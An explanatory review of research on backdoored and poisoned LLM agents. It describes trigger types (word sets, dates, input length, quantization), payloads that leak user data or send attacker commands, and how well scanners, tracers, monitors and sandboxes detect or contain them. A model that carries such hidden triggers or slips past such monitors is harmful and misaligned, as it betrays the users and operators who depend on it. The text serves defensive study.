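| Topic or context, such as the Linux kernel | The user's task or project | Almost certainly, for people who work on it |
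| Date | The clock | Yes, everyone who uses the model on that date |
| Combination of conditions | Possibly a different source for each part | Only when all the parts coincide |

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, distinguish attackers who can use the finished system from those who can't. An attacker with access to a public chatbot can type a rare string, but this sets off the payload in the attacker's own session, so it mainly threatens the company running the model. An attacker without access has to plant the trigger where an agent will read it or choose a condition that other people will meet without the attacker's help. Yang and colleagues similarly note that ordinary customers of a shopping agent would set off an attack triggered by a phrase as common as "buy sneakers".

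### Ordinary words

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* tested ordinary words as triggers in an attack named Back-Reveal. The backdoor should fire when a question contains every word in a chosen set of one to five, in any order. One set, for people who stream video, is "OBS" (a recording program) and "Twitch" (a streaming site). The researchers call these triggers semantic because the words naturally occur together in questions about the subject. But the condition is that the words themselves appear, so a question with the same meaning but different wording wouldn't meet it.

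The tests covered three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using questions about streaming, medical care and education. An attack counted as successful if the model made one call to read the user's stored details and then another to the attacker's server. Success rates ranged from 94.3% to 98.8% and rose slightly with the number of trigger words. On 5,000 general questions, backdoors with one trigger word misfired 0.8% to 1.2% of the time, and those with two or more misfired at most 0.3% of the time.

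The false-trigger rate could be much higher than these figures among the model's intended users. The general questions came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and few of them are likely to concern video streaming. People are most likely to set off a two-word backdoor by mistake when their question contains one of the words, such as when a streamer asks about OBS without mentioning Twitch. The paper describes the clean training examples as lacking the trigger terms, so they may not have taught the model that one word is not enough to trigger the backdoor.

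The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports using 2,500 generated examples for each of 50 word sets per subject, or 125,000 per subject. A publisher could supply that much data, and could also advertise the model as a specialist assistant for streamers, which would attract the people who use the trigger words. The paper calls the experiment strong evidence that the attack is feasible, but not that it is common.

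### Dates

Many harnesses tell the model the date, so a date trigger can work without anyone having to supply it. In *SilentCall*, the poisoned conversations gave the year as 2026 and the clean ones gave one of six earlier years. When the models always output the most likely token, the payload appeared in at most 0.6% of conversations dated before 2026. When they sampled at a temperature of 1, the attack still succeeded about 98% of the time.

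Every triggered conversation in training and testing was dated 2026. The paper describes the backdoor as active from the chosen year onward, but a model that had learned to respond only to 2026 would pass the same tests. It is therefore unknown whether the payload would still appear in 2027, which matters to anyone who keeps a model for several years.

If the trigger is a date, tests run under earlier dates would probably find nothing, and the behaviour would then be triggered for every user at once. That could do a lot of damage quickly, though simultaneous reports from many users would also make the problem easier to spot than scattered failures over months.

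### The length of the input

Wen and colleagues used the length of the input as the trigger, regardless of what the text means. Language models can detect length because they receive information about each token's position, which they need to process tokens in order. The researchers trained models to show the poisoned behaviour on inputs above a certain length, within a range of lengths, or of one exact length. On a simple classification task, where the payload was a wrong label, all three kinds of trigger succeeded more than 96% of the time in four small models.

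To check that position was responsible, the researchers changed only the position information given to one model. Inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the threshold of 90, received the attacker's label 24.2% of the time, which matches how often that label naturally occurs. With the same text, doubling the distance between positions raised this rate to 81.7%, and tripling the distance raised it to 100%. Shifting all positions by an equal amount had no effect. The model was therefore responding to the distances between tokens, not to the wording.

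A user can set off a length trigger just by continuing to talk, because each turn adds to the input until it crosses the threshold. Wen and colleagues tested this with a payload that emails the conversation to the attacker. The model wrote the call to send the email in 1% of trials with conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% with those between 500 and 700 tokens, and 78.1% with those of 700 tokens or more. In 75% of trials in the longest group, the call also contained the right conversation, judging by its first 30 tokens.

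The longest group had only 32 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. Wen and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, and they didn't assume that a harness would run the call. A threshold of several hundred tokens would also work poorly against coding agents, because their standing instructions and tool descriptions often exceed it before the user types anything. The payload would then appear in most sessions, and somebody would soon notice. An attacker would need a much higher threshold, which the experiment didn't test.

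Ordinary training data also contains many long inputs with harmless answers, which can weaken the effect of the poisoned ones. In the classification task, adding 100 such conflicting examples lowered the attack's success rate to 94.9% when the trigger was a length threshold and 78.1% when it was an exact length. A contributor to a large dataset could face thousands of these examples.

The model also learns a less precise condition than the one the attacker chose. In another test, Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its standing instructions when the input reached 64 tokens. The model did so in 15% of trials at 60 tokens, but in every trial only at 67 tokens or more. Some false triggers are therefore likely just below the threshold.

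### Combinations of conditions

Requiring a combination of triggers lets an attacker narrow the target, but a model may learn only the easiest part of the combination. Wen and colleagues wanted a backdoor that required both a particular word and a long input. With ordinary sampling of the training data, the word also set off the payload in short inputs, even though the data included clean examples with only the word or only the length. They think this happened because a distinctive word is easier to detect than a length. Adding more clean examples near the length threshold largely solved the problem. This is another reason to test Back-Reveal with only some of the words present.

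One condition in a combination can lie outside the input, such as whether the model has been quantized. People often quantize models to save memory, which means rounding each weight so that it can be stored with fewer bits. Two different weights can round to the same stored value, just as 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3 when rounded to one decimal place. Because rounding changes the weights slightly, a model can behave well with its original weights but differently once it is quantized.

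In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) exploited this difference in six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The payload appeared only if the input contained the trigger and the user had compressed the model. They tested three payloads: a call to the wrong tool, an attacker's marker inserted into an otherwise correct call, and a recommendation for a particular travel company. None of the triggered tests produced the payload before compression, but afterwards success rates ranged from 76% to 100% across the models and payloads.

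Each of those figures is the highest among three compression formats, so the rate might be lower for a user who chose another format. In a smaller test of two other methods, the attack succeeded 87% of the time with one and never with the other. False triggers also varied by payload. The call to the wrong tool never appeared without its trigger, but the inserted marker did in up to 13% of cases.

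Here, the attacker supplies the trigger, and the user compresses the model, often just by changing one setting when loading it. The trigger needn't come from the user. When Liu and Yan put it in a tool result, the compressed 9-billion-parameter model produced the payload in all 30 trials. The same model never produced it in 30 trials with the original weights or in 30 trials with a clean tool result.

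In this attack, the same input is harmless in one copy of the model and harmful in another, so the definition of the trigger has to include how the user runs the model as well as the input. The attacker must also be able to adjust the weights after training, so someone who only contributes training examples couldn't carry it out.

### From the trigger to its effect

Even a reliable backdoor causes harm only if four events occur:

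1. The trigger reaches the model.
2. The model produces the payload.
3. The harness accepts the call and executes it.
4. The command has its intended effect.

If $T$, $M$, $H$ and $E$ stand for these events, the chance of harm through the trigger in one session is

$$P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(H \mid T, M)\,P(E \mid T, M, H).$$

Suppose people run 1,000 sessions with a poisoned agent, and 2% of them, or 20, contain the trigger. If the model produces the payload in 60% of those, that makes 12 payloads, and if the harness runs half of them, it runs six. Some of these may still fail, for instance because a program is missing or the attacker's server is down. If two fail, four sessions end in harm.

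An attack success rate usually covers only the 60% in this example. Raising it to 100% would increase the number of executions from 6 to 10, but changing how common the trigger is can have a much larger effect. At the same rates, a date that has already arrived would apply to all 1,000 sessions and give 300 executions, while a string that occurs in one session in 10,000 would give 0.03. The studies of Back-Reveal, *SilentCall*, *AGENTQ* and *MetaBackdoor* all create the trigger themselves, so none measures how common it would be in real use.

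False triggers matter more than their small percentages suggest, because most sessions don't contain the trigger. In the same example, a false-trigger rate of 1% per session would produce about 10 payloads in the other 980 sessions. If the harness runs half of them, that adds about 5 executions, so nearly half of all executions would affect people the attacker didn't intend to target.

Liu and Yan's experiments show why researchers should separate what the model produces from what the harness accepts. They first adapted an earlier compression attack directly to agents, and the triggered payload appeared in 93% to 100% of tests. But the model had also become bad at writing tool calls. On harmless requests, it made about five calls where one was needed, and its calls matched the correct ones only 31% of the time, compared with 73% for their final version. A harness would reject many malformed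 calls, and a user would probably give up on such a model, so the attack would rarely work in practice despite its high success rate in tests.

### Repeated attempts

A user or an agent may encounter the trigger many times, which gives the backdoor more chances to work. If each attempt is independent and has a 9% chance of success, the formula behind Hu and colleagues' Pass@32 gives about a 95% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts.

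The 9% is an average, and different contexts can have very different chances behind it. Suppose one user makes all 32 attempts in the same context, such as a single software project:

| What lies behind the 9% average | At least one success in 32 attempts in one context |
|---|---|
| Every context has a 9% chance | 95% |
| Half have an 18% chance, half have none | 50% |
| 9% of contexts always succeed, the rest never do | 9% |

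In this calculation, variation between contexts can only lower the result. Real contexts vary a lot. In Syros and colleagues' tests, the same poisoned model almost always ran the payload in one project and never did in another. The 95% is more realistic for an attacker who doesn't mind which user is hit, because all three rows give about 95% if the 32 attempts come from 32 contexts drawn at random.

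Even separate users' attempts aren't fully independent, because users often share software. If they all run one of Liu and Yan's models without compressing it, or use a harness that blocks the payload, their attempts will tend to fail together. A model that always outputs the most likely token will also normally give the same answer for exactly the same context, so repeating a failed attempt won't usually help.

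One attempt can also affect the next. If the payload deletes the project, there is nothing left to work on, and a user who notices an odd command may stop using the model. The attack may also succeed more often later in a session, because a conversation that has passed a length threshold normally stays above it.

The Back-Reveal paper estimates how many of ten personal details an agent would leak over a five-turn conversation. It treats each turn as an independent attempt and arrives at about 7.8, which it calls an upper bound because it assumes that the user keeps answering and the trigger stays in the conversation. When this has only a 50% chance of happening at each turn, the estimate falls to 2.6. The exact numbers are doubtful, since the paper's formula gives roughly 5 to 6.5 details for a fully cooperative user, rather than 7.8. But the large drop shows how much a result for repeated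 attempts can depend on what the user does between them.

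## Detecting poisoned data and models and containing their commands

Developers can check the data for poison before training, test the finished model, or trace a harmful output back to the training examples that caused it. Anyone who runs an agent can restrict what its commands can do. These defences need different information. For example, someone who has only downloaded a model can't examine its training data, but they can limit its commands without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

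### Checking the data before training

A provenance record lists where each training example came from, who added it and when. It often includes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the example. With these records, a developer who finds one poisoned example can remove everything else from the same contributor. But a hash only proves that an example hasn't changed since it was recorded, so an example that was already poisoned still has a valid hash. The records also help little with text crawled from the web, because they identify the website but not the person who left a comment on it.

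Provenance also matters for finished models because there is no established way to certify that a downloaded model is free of backdoors, as Syros and colleagues note. *SilentCall* adds that many people run compressed copies of published models, and that whoever makes a copy could add a backdoor. A useful provenance record would therefore cover everyone who has handled the weights, not just the original publisher.

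Commands are easier to review than ordinary text because a developer can sort them by what they do. In a collection of Bash commands, most answers probably just read or rearrange local files. The developer could pick out every answer that deletes files, contacts an outside address or runs downloaded code, and check those by hand. A network call in answer to the notes request would stand out, since searching a folder doesn't need one.

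Automatic review is less dependable. Gao, Quan and colleagues tested several ways to find poisoned files in code used for training in *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026). Static analysis, which checks code for known flaws without running it, failed on disguised payloads. A language model that reviewed the code also did badly, and grouping files by how a model represents them didn't separate poisoned files from clean ones.

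When poisoned files are rare, even a good filter can flag far more clean files than poisoned ones. In most of Gao and colleagues' tests, the data contained 20 poisoned files and 80,000 clean ones. A filter that caught 90% of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones would flag 18 poisoned files and 800 clean ones, so somebody would have to read 818 files to find those 18. It would miss the other two. Reviewing executable answers also can't catch payloads that no file contains in full, or associations planted as ordinary prose.

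Test runs can reveal effects that are hard to see in a command's text. The developer runs each command on a disposable machine with dummy files and no real passwords, then records which files changed and which addresses the command contacted. If a training example answers a request to list notes with a command that deletes something, the example is bad, whether or not anyone meant harm. But a test run covers only one set of conditions, so a harmful command may do nothing because a program is missing or the folder is empty.

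Commands that download and run code are the hardest to check, because whoever controls the address can replace the script at any time. A setup command may install the right program when a developer tests it and a malicious one when a user runs it months later, even though the training example and the model's output haven't changed.

One remedy is to accept only downloads that match a hash recorded during the review. The later script wouldn't match, so it wouldn't run. This also blocks every legitimate update until somebody reviews the new version. The harness also needs a trustworthy list of hashes, because a poisoned model could supply a false hash.

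### What clean tests can show

The obvious way to test a finished model is to give it many ordinary requests and watch for harmful commands. If the payload appears with probability $p$ on each prompt, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

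If a model produces no payload on 10,000 clean prompts, the upper limit on its payload rate is about 0.03%. This limit applies only to prompts like those tested. If none of them contained the trigger, a model that produces the payload every time it sees the trigger would be as likely to pass as a model with no backdoor.

Testing more prompts helps only if some of them are likely to contain the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one session in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of including it, but a million sessions of real use would include it about ten times.

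Standard benchmarks have the same weakness. On TruthfulQA, which measures how truthfully a model answers, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model in *SilentCall* scored within 0.3 points of one fine-tuned on clean data. On XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, the poisoned models scored higher than the clean one.

Random prompting can fail to uncover a backdoor even when people know there is one. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a public puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three 671-billion-parameter models. Contestants had the full weights. zxsimon lists automated random prompting among the approaches that didn't quite work.

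Sampling at a high temperature improves the odds because it makes unlikely answers more common. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 0.1%, a temperature of 2 raises that to about 3%. In the *SilentCall* tests at this temperature, the poisoned models produced the payload on 2.1% to 4.1% of prompts without the trigger, compared with at most 0.6% when they always chose the most likely token. Models fine-tuned on clean data never produced it in 12,000 high-temperature trials. However, the researchers found the payload by searching for a string they already knew. A defender would have to spot an unknown command among the erratic outputs that high temperatures produce in any model.

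*SilentCall* also tests an audit that measures how far fine-tuning has moved a model's weights from those of the original model. The researchers compared each poisoned model with a clean one trained the same way. The largest shift was 2.2 times as great in the poisoned model as in the clean one at 4 billion parameters, and about 1.5 times as great at 8 billion. A model hub could train such a comparison model, but it would have to trust the publisher's description of the training. The researchers also made their clean models by leaving out the poisoned half of the data, which a real defender couldn't identify.

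### Microsoft's search for triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. It requires the weights, but no training data and no knowledge of the trigger. It exploits the fact that the backdoored models they studied had memorised their poisoned examples, often more exactly than the clean ones. The scan has four steps:

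1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and let it continue, under 510 combinations of sampling settings. The model often writes out training examples, including poisoned ones.
2. Search these outputs for strings that keep recurring, because the trigger appears in many of the poisoned examples.
3. Cut the strings into short candidates, put each one in front of a few simple questions, and score how the model reacts.
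4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

The score for a candidate $x$ is an average over a set of prompts $P$, and lower values are more suspicious:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\mathrm{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\mathrm{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\mathrm{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each part. $L_{\mathrm{attn}}$ measures attention, or how strongly the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. $L_{\mathrm{ent}}$ mainly measures the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, which also drops if the trigger leads to a fixed answer. $L_{\mathrm{div}}$ is the average log-probability that the model still gives to its normal answer, which drops if the trigger changes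 that answer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat a fixed hostile sentence. It detected 36 of them and missed the other five because the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not rank among the ten best candidates. The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt states a certain year. In one of these five, the recovered string looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

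The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. A hub that hosts thousands of models would need evidence of a much lower rate before it could reject uploads automatically.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words could also set off backdoors that make chatbots give harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

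Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed output, and recommends using it alongside other defences. A planted command that never varies seems close to this case, but Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test tool calls. Their final step also used a different measure for each kind of backdoor, so someone would need to design one for commands. The scanner also prompts the model with simple questions outside any harness, so a backdoor that requires a certain tool as well as a keyword, as one of Syros and colleagues' did, wouldn't activate even if the scan used the right keyword.

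It is also unclear whether the scanner can find backdoors planted in pretraining, because all the test models learned theirs through fine-tuning. A model trained on 100 billion tokens may be less likely to reproduce the poisoned documents when given an almost empty prompt.

Trigger topics are harder to recover than trigger strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to users who write obsessively about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, since all the texts were short and used the same sampling settings. Still, it suggests that the scanner would struggle with a condition like AISLE's, which covers the whole Linux kernel.

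Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as the year being 2028. They assumed that the defender already knows the harmful action and wants to find its trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares a range of methods on one benchmark and reports that some could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor. The searches tended to find jailbreaks, inputs that make a model misbehave even without a backdoor. A flag can still be enough for a company that can choose another model.

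Noticing a backdoor as it fires may be easier than finding its trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it runs. In deliberately backdoored models, they ranked cases where the model was about to misbehave above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. This worked even when their training examples didn't contain the trigger. According to the paper, the result may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained with such a classifier in mind.

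### Tracing a harmful output to its source

If a harmful suggestion gets through, the developer will want to know which examples taught it. Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer (July 2026) for this purpose. It uses the fine-tuning data and a user's report, which contains the user's code and the model's completion. The tracing has three stages:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a structured description of the unsafe behaviour, ignoring surface details such as variable names.
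2. A smaller model converts the unsafe snippet and every function in the training data into lists of numbers. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files that contain the most similar functions.
3. GPT-4.1 compares each of these files with the description and decides whether it contains the same unsafe logic.

In the second stage, each file gets the score of its most similar function, so a long file doesn't hide a short payload. Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on eight published attacks with three weaknesses: unsafe rendering of web pages, web requests without certificate checks, and network services open to every connection. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, even for the TrojanPuzzle attack, which leaves part of the payload out of its files. Ten other methods missed between 17% and 100%. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer identified, the attacks succeeded at most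 3% of the time. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost about $0.33.

In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a false-positive rate that the paper rounds to 0.00. But there were only 20 poisoned files, so about two thirds of the flagged files were clean. The false-positive rate would also be low even if GPT-4.1 judged the files badly, because CodeTracer can't flag more than 500 files, or about 0.6% of the data, for any one completion.

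Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises a related doubt about the test data. All three weaknesses are common in ordinary code, so a low false-positive rate means little unless enough of the clean files resemble the poisoned ones. Gao and colleagues drew the clean files at random from popular public projects, and some of them probably contain the same weaknesses by accident. Counting those files separately would show whether CodeTracer can distinguish planted flaws from accidental ones. A developer may not mind losing insecure code from the training data, but would need to know whether a flaw was planted before accusing a contributor.

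The article also notes that GPT-4.1 both writes the description and judges the matches, and that some of the competing methods came from the same research group. Gao and colleagues partly address the concern about GPT-4.1 by showing that CodeTracer also worked well with other models, including Llama-3.1-70B.

CodeTracer can't help until somebody notices and reports the harmful output. Gao and colleagues assume that these reports are honest, although an attacker could invent one to get a rival's code removed. They suggest that a person check the reports first. The chain from a training example to a harmful action may be longer in agents, which they leave to future work. A search for similar code would also probably miss an association that the model learned from prose.

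### Checking a command against the request

An agent's harness can check a command before running it. In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, Li and colleagues propose ReAgent, which has the possibly poisoned model check its own work. At each step, the model compares its action with the reasoning that led to it. When the task is finished, it reconstructs the user's request from its reasoning and compares this with the real request. If an agent deleted a table after the user asked for an update, the reconstructed request would probably mention a deletion.

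The researchers tested ReAgent on three models, with half of the training data poisoned. In some attacks the harm appeared only in the action, and in others the model's reasoning mentioned it too:

| Task | Where the harm appeared | Attacks that escaped detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Action only | 24% to 47% | 3% to 6% |
| Operating system | Reasoning and action | 24% to 30% | 4% to 5% |
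| Database | Action only | 2% to 33% | 5% to 10% |
| Database | Reasoning and action | 4% to 10% | 6% to 8% |
| Shopping | Action only | 10% to 48% | 12% to 22% |
| Shopping | Reasoning and action | 12% to 37% | 16% to 24% |

This is a large improvement over having the agent reword each request, which let through at least 97% of the database attacks. But at least about a quarter of the operating-system attacks still escaped detection, and those were the ones that deleted files. The comparison with the user's request also happens after the agent has run its commands, which is too late to prevent harm. A model's visible reasoning may not reveal a backdoor.

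ReAgent has the most trouble when the harmful action fits the user's request. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem for the shopping agent that buys only Adidas sneakers. It also arises when a model answers a setup request with a planted command.

*SilentCall* uses separate models as the monitor. A small classifier rates each call in about 4 milliseconds. A larger model then reads the conversation around the calls rated most dangerous and decides whether the request justifies them. In a test with 10,007 calls, the recommended version caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. However, all the malicious calls contained the same payload, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would detect others.

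With a false-alarm rate of 1.73% per call, an agent that makes 50 calls has about a 58% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The monitor also added an average of 520 milliseconds per call, or 26 seconds over 50 calls. The delay would be shorter in ordinary use, because every copy of the payload in the test went to the slower model.

### Limiting what a command can do

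The remaining defences don't require anyone to recognise a bad command. Syros and colleagues recommend running agents in a sandbox and giving them only the tools they need, though they don't measure how much this interferes with ordinary work. The notes request shows where the costs lie. To list the unfinished notes, the agent only has to read one folder, so a payload that needs anything more will run into a limit:

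| Limit | Effect on a payload added to the notes request | What can still go wrong | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: read-only access to the project folder | It can't delete or change the project | It can read any passwords stored in the folder | The agent can't edit a file until somebody grants more access |
| Isolation: a disposable copy of the project on a separate virtual machine | Deletion destroys only the copy | The user may copy altered files back into the real project | Setup takes time, and the agent lacks the user's accounts and programs |
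| Network limits: no outside connections | It can't upload data or download a script | It can still damage local files | The agent can't install packages or look up documentation |
| Human approval: the user confirms each call | The user can reject the extra call | The user may approve it without reading it | Work stops at every call |

Several of these limits together would make most payloads harmless here, and the search would still work. Asking the user to approve commands is more tiring for them, but a harness could run simple read-only commands automatically and ask only before deletions, uploads and installations. The user would then see few enough requests to read them properly. Each request should show the exact command, since an agent's summary may omit the payload.

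If the harness grants only the permissions that a request needs, it blocks a payload whenever

$$N_{\text{payload}} \not\subseteq N_{\text{request}},$$

where each $N$ is a set of permissions. For the notes request, $N_{\text{request}}$ contains only permission to read the folder, so deletion and uploads both fail. A request to set up a new project may need permission to write files, use the network and run downloaded code. A payload that installs the attacker's program needs nothing else, so these permissions can't block it.

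Isolation would still protect the rest of the user's machine during such a setup. The network limit could also allow only a few approved package sites, which would block a script from an unknown address but not a malicious package on an approved site. The user would then have to do without software hosted elsewhere or approve each new site by hand.

The user or a fixed rule in the harness also has to set the permissions for each request, because if the agent sets them, a poisoned model can include whatever permissions its payload requires. Fixed rules are more practical for narrow jobs, such as searching one folder, than for general programming, where one task may need to read files and the next may need to install software.
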